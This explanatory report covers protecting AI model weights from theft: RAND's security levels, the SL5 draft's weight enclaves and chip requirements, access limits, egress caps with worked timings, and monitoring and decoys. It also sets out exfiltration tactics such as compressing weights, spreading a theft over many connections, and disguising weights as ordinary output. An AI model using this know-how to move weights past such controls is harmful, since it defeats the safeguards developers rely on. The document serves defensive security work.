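The special device at SL5 would work like a secure chip, but would hold the weights instead of a key. It would run and fine-tune the model, but have no function for sending the weights out. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device and considered SL5 unachievable at the time.

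These levels rest mainly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and revised the requirements with them over several rounds. It also looked for real cases of each attack method and found them for most. But it did not test the levels by having attackers of each category try to break into systems at each level.

The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each level above. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts overwhelmingly agreed on confidential computing and well-built basic infrastructure. A company can reasonably use the levels to find gaps in its defences, but meeting SL4 on paper is weak evidence that it could keep out an OC4 operation.

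### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed requirements for the highest level, SL5. It is a preliminary draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

The draft puts systems that need direct access to the weights in Weight Enclaves, which are small isolated networks, each at a single site. Only tested and signed code may run there, and interactive coding is forbidden, so an engineer couldn't start a debugger on a live model server without prior approval. This is a big change from current practice. RAND noted in 2024 that many existing workflows, including popular debugging software, give the user full access to the weights.

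Inside an enclave, the accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) must protect the weights even when the host computer is in an attacker's hands:

- Each chip has an identity key from the factory, which the host can't read, and uses it to sign attestation reports.
- The chip itself decides which of its memory the host may access. It shuts the host out before decrypting any data, and lets it back in only after encrypting the data again.
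- Chips encrypt everything they send to one another.
- Sensors detect tampering wherever data is in plaintext, including the computing cores, and the chip may respond by erasing the data.
- The chip runs only signed code, down to the individual operations that make up a calculation.

Signed code isn't enough, because a hostile host could run individually harmless operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip's firmware could accept only approved sequences. Alternatively, developers could merge many operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of these can leak data.

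No chip on sale seems to meet every requirement on the list. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification still depend on the CPU's protected environment, and that commercial products exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover. Their open questions include whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

For links between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. This makes the devices independent in the sense used in the arithmetic above, but two products also have more settings to get wrong.

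Like RAND's levels, the standard is based on expert judgement. The task force developed it in workshops with government specialists, data-centre operators and security staff from AI companies. Nobody can test the full design until the chips exist.

### Fewer copies and narrower access

Some measures reduce the damage from a successful memory read, or the number of people who could attempt one. The simplest is to keep fewer copies of the weights. If each of 20 machines with the weights has an independent 5% chance of a break-in over a year, the chance that at least one leaks is 64%. With 3 machines it is 14%. A large service can't run on 3 machines, but it can remove copies from places that don't serve customers. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 already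 forbids keeping them there.

At SL3, RAND would allow 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Staff can do most work through a narrow interface that never shows them the weights. For ordinary use, the interface takes in text and returns text. For fine-tuning, it can accept inputs, return the outputs of the model's last layer, and then accept corrections to that layer. Even a function that returns only one weight at a time can expose the whole model, because a user can call it repeatedly until he has every weight.

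Researchers who need more freedom could run any code they like on a machine that releases very little data. RAND's example is a limit of 400 KB an hour. At that rate, the machine could release at most 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35% of a 1 TB model.

RAND's other example sets a looser limit of 1 GB a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. An intruder who took over all 50 could copy 1 TB in 20 months, or a version compressed to a quarter of that size in 5 months. The total across all accounts therefore needs its own limit.

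Someone who controls the kernel can bypass all of these interfaces, so the defence then depends on limiting what data can leave over the network.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. Because model weights are large, the limit slows their theft even if the attacker has read every byte of memory. Sending a 1 TB model (8 × 10¹² bits) takes 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

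RAND requires such limits in hardware at SL4, for example through low-capacity cables. It suggests capping the total at about 5% of the weights' size per year, or 50 GB for a 1 TB model.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete 1 TB model | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
| The same model cut from 16 to 4 bits per weight | 250 GB | 33 minutes | 23 days | 5 years |
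| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 62.5 GB | 8 minutes | 6 days | 15 months |
| A complete model with 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 2 minutes | 36 hours | 4 months |
| A 256-bit key | 32 bytes | Under a microsecond | 0.3 milliseconds | 0.02 seconds |

The second and third rows show why compression matters. Models still work fairly well at 4 bits per weight, so a thief doesn't need to take the weights at full precision. Many large models also consist of "experts", only some of which handle any given token, and a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their actual size, and preferably smaller still. It also warns that the approach may stop working if small models become dangerous.

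The last row shows that egress limits can't protect a key, so the encrypted model file has to stay inside the network too, or the key needs separate protection.

Whether a limit is practical depends on how much the service has to send. At about 4 bytes of text per token, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second, enough for 625 users at 50 tokens per second each. A service with a million simultaneous users at that speed needs 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would have 1 TB in less than an hour and a half. Experts in RAND's study argued heatedly about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The disagreement may partly reflect this difference in volume, since on these figures both views could be right about different services.

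The SL5 draft avoids much of this difficulty because it is designed mainly for a company that uses its models internally for research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing traffic further by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and by keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. They acknowledge that the method only works if the weights are much larger than the necessary output. They leave the limit to be set according to the model's size and the expected attackers.

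### Other ways out

A limit on one connection achieves little if there are others. With ten connections of 1 megabit per second each, the time needed to steal the model falls from 93 days to 9.3. The same happens if ten sites hold the same model and the thief takes a tenth from each. Backup links and the management network also need to count towards the total. RAND's SL4 therefore caps the combined bandwidth of all connections.

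The thief may also carry the weights out physically. A fingernail-sized memory card can hold 1 TB, and no network device will detect it. At SL4, RAND bans phones, laptops and memory sticks near the machines and recommends removing or sealing the machines' USB ports. At SL5, any device that carries data out of the isolated network must be able to hold no more than 1% of the weights, and several people must approve each transfer. Transfers may not exceed 50 GB a month in total. For a 1 TB model, this monthly limit is twelve times looser than the SL4 example, so the protection at SL5 comes mostly from the approvals.

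Stealing a server is of limited use because the weights in HBM fade soon after the power goes off, and the disks hold encrypted files whose key should be elsewhere. But Thiergart and colleagues require large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media, which can also be stolen, so the safety of each shipment depends on keeping the key separate from it. Requiring physical transfer may also make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, which the draft lists as an unresolved problem.

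### Alerts and the time they need

A production model server should never have a debugger attached, so an operator can set an alarm for any attempt to attach one. Large copies from GPU memory to main memory are also suspicious, because weights normally move the other way, and only at startup. Planned checkpoints are an exception, which the operator would have to register with the monitoring system.

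Someone who controls the kernel can read memory without triggering such alerts, and can suppress later ones. Monitoring is most likely to detect the intruder before that, when they log in from an unusual place or load a kernel module. The record must then leave the machine at once. At SL4, RAND calls for one-way connections that let a server add to the logs but never change them. It also calls for checking every communication against a short list of known behaviours, with an alert for anything else.

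An operator can also set up a decoy, a fake set of weights on a server that no employee has reason to use, and raise an alarm when someone opens it. RAND includes decoys in SL3 but reports that many experts think they don't work.

Egress limits and monitoring work better together because the limits slow a theft, which gives the defender more time to notice it. Suppose the monitoring system has an independent 5% chance of detecting a theft on each day that it continues. It would then have about a 0.5% chance of detecting a 2.2-hour theft and a 99% chance of detecting a 93-day theft. But if the thief disguises the weights as ordinary answers and the system can't recognise the disguise, it may miss the theft on all 93 days. The defender should therefore watch for several different signs, such as total volume, unreadable output and odd connection times.

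Egress limits do little to protect a company's research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of these can leak in a brief conversation or from a glance at a screen.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is one of the more specific public accounts. It describes the safeguards the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's SL3, though both are aimed mainly at attackers less capable than states.

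In its announcement, Anthropic says it has more than 100 security controls. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and employees' computers run only approved programs. It also describes "preliminary" egress controls, which limit outgoing traffic from the places where weights are kept and can block unusual flows. It hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken deeply into its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed. As a side benefit, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

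The announcement describes these controls but gives no figure for the egress limit and no results from attempts to get past it, so an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic expected its first implementation to be imperfect. Under the policy then in force, it also judged for itself whether the weights were "highly protected" against non-state attackers. It replaced that policy in February 2026, so the 2025 account is not a reliable guide to its present commitments.

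Contributing to a standard is even weaker evidence. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but note that contributing doesn't imply endorsement of the whole document. It also doesn't show that either company has built what the document describes.

A developer could show how well its controls work by letting outsiders attack them. At SL3, RAND recommends an elite, well-funded external team with the system's source code and an employee's login. At SL4, it adds testers who start on the server that holds the weights and look for a way out, and software that continually tries to reach the internet from inside. These tests suit egress limits especially well because they start as if the inner layers had already failed. The developer could then publish how much data the team got out, over how many days and through which exits.

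Even if testers made 20 independent attempts and all of them failed, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. A state with a billion-dollar budget may also know methods that the testers don't.
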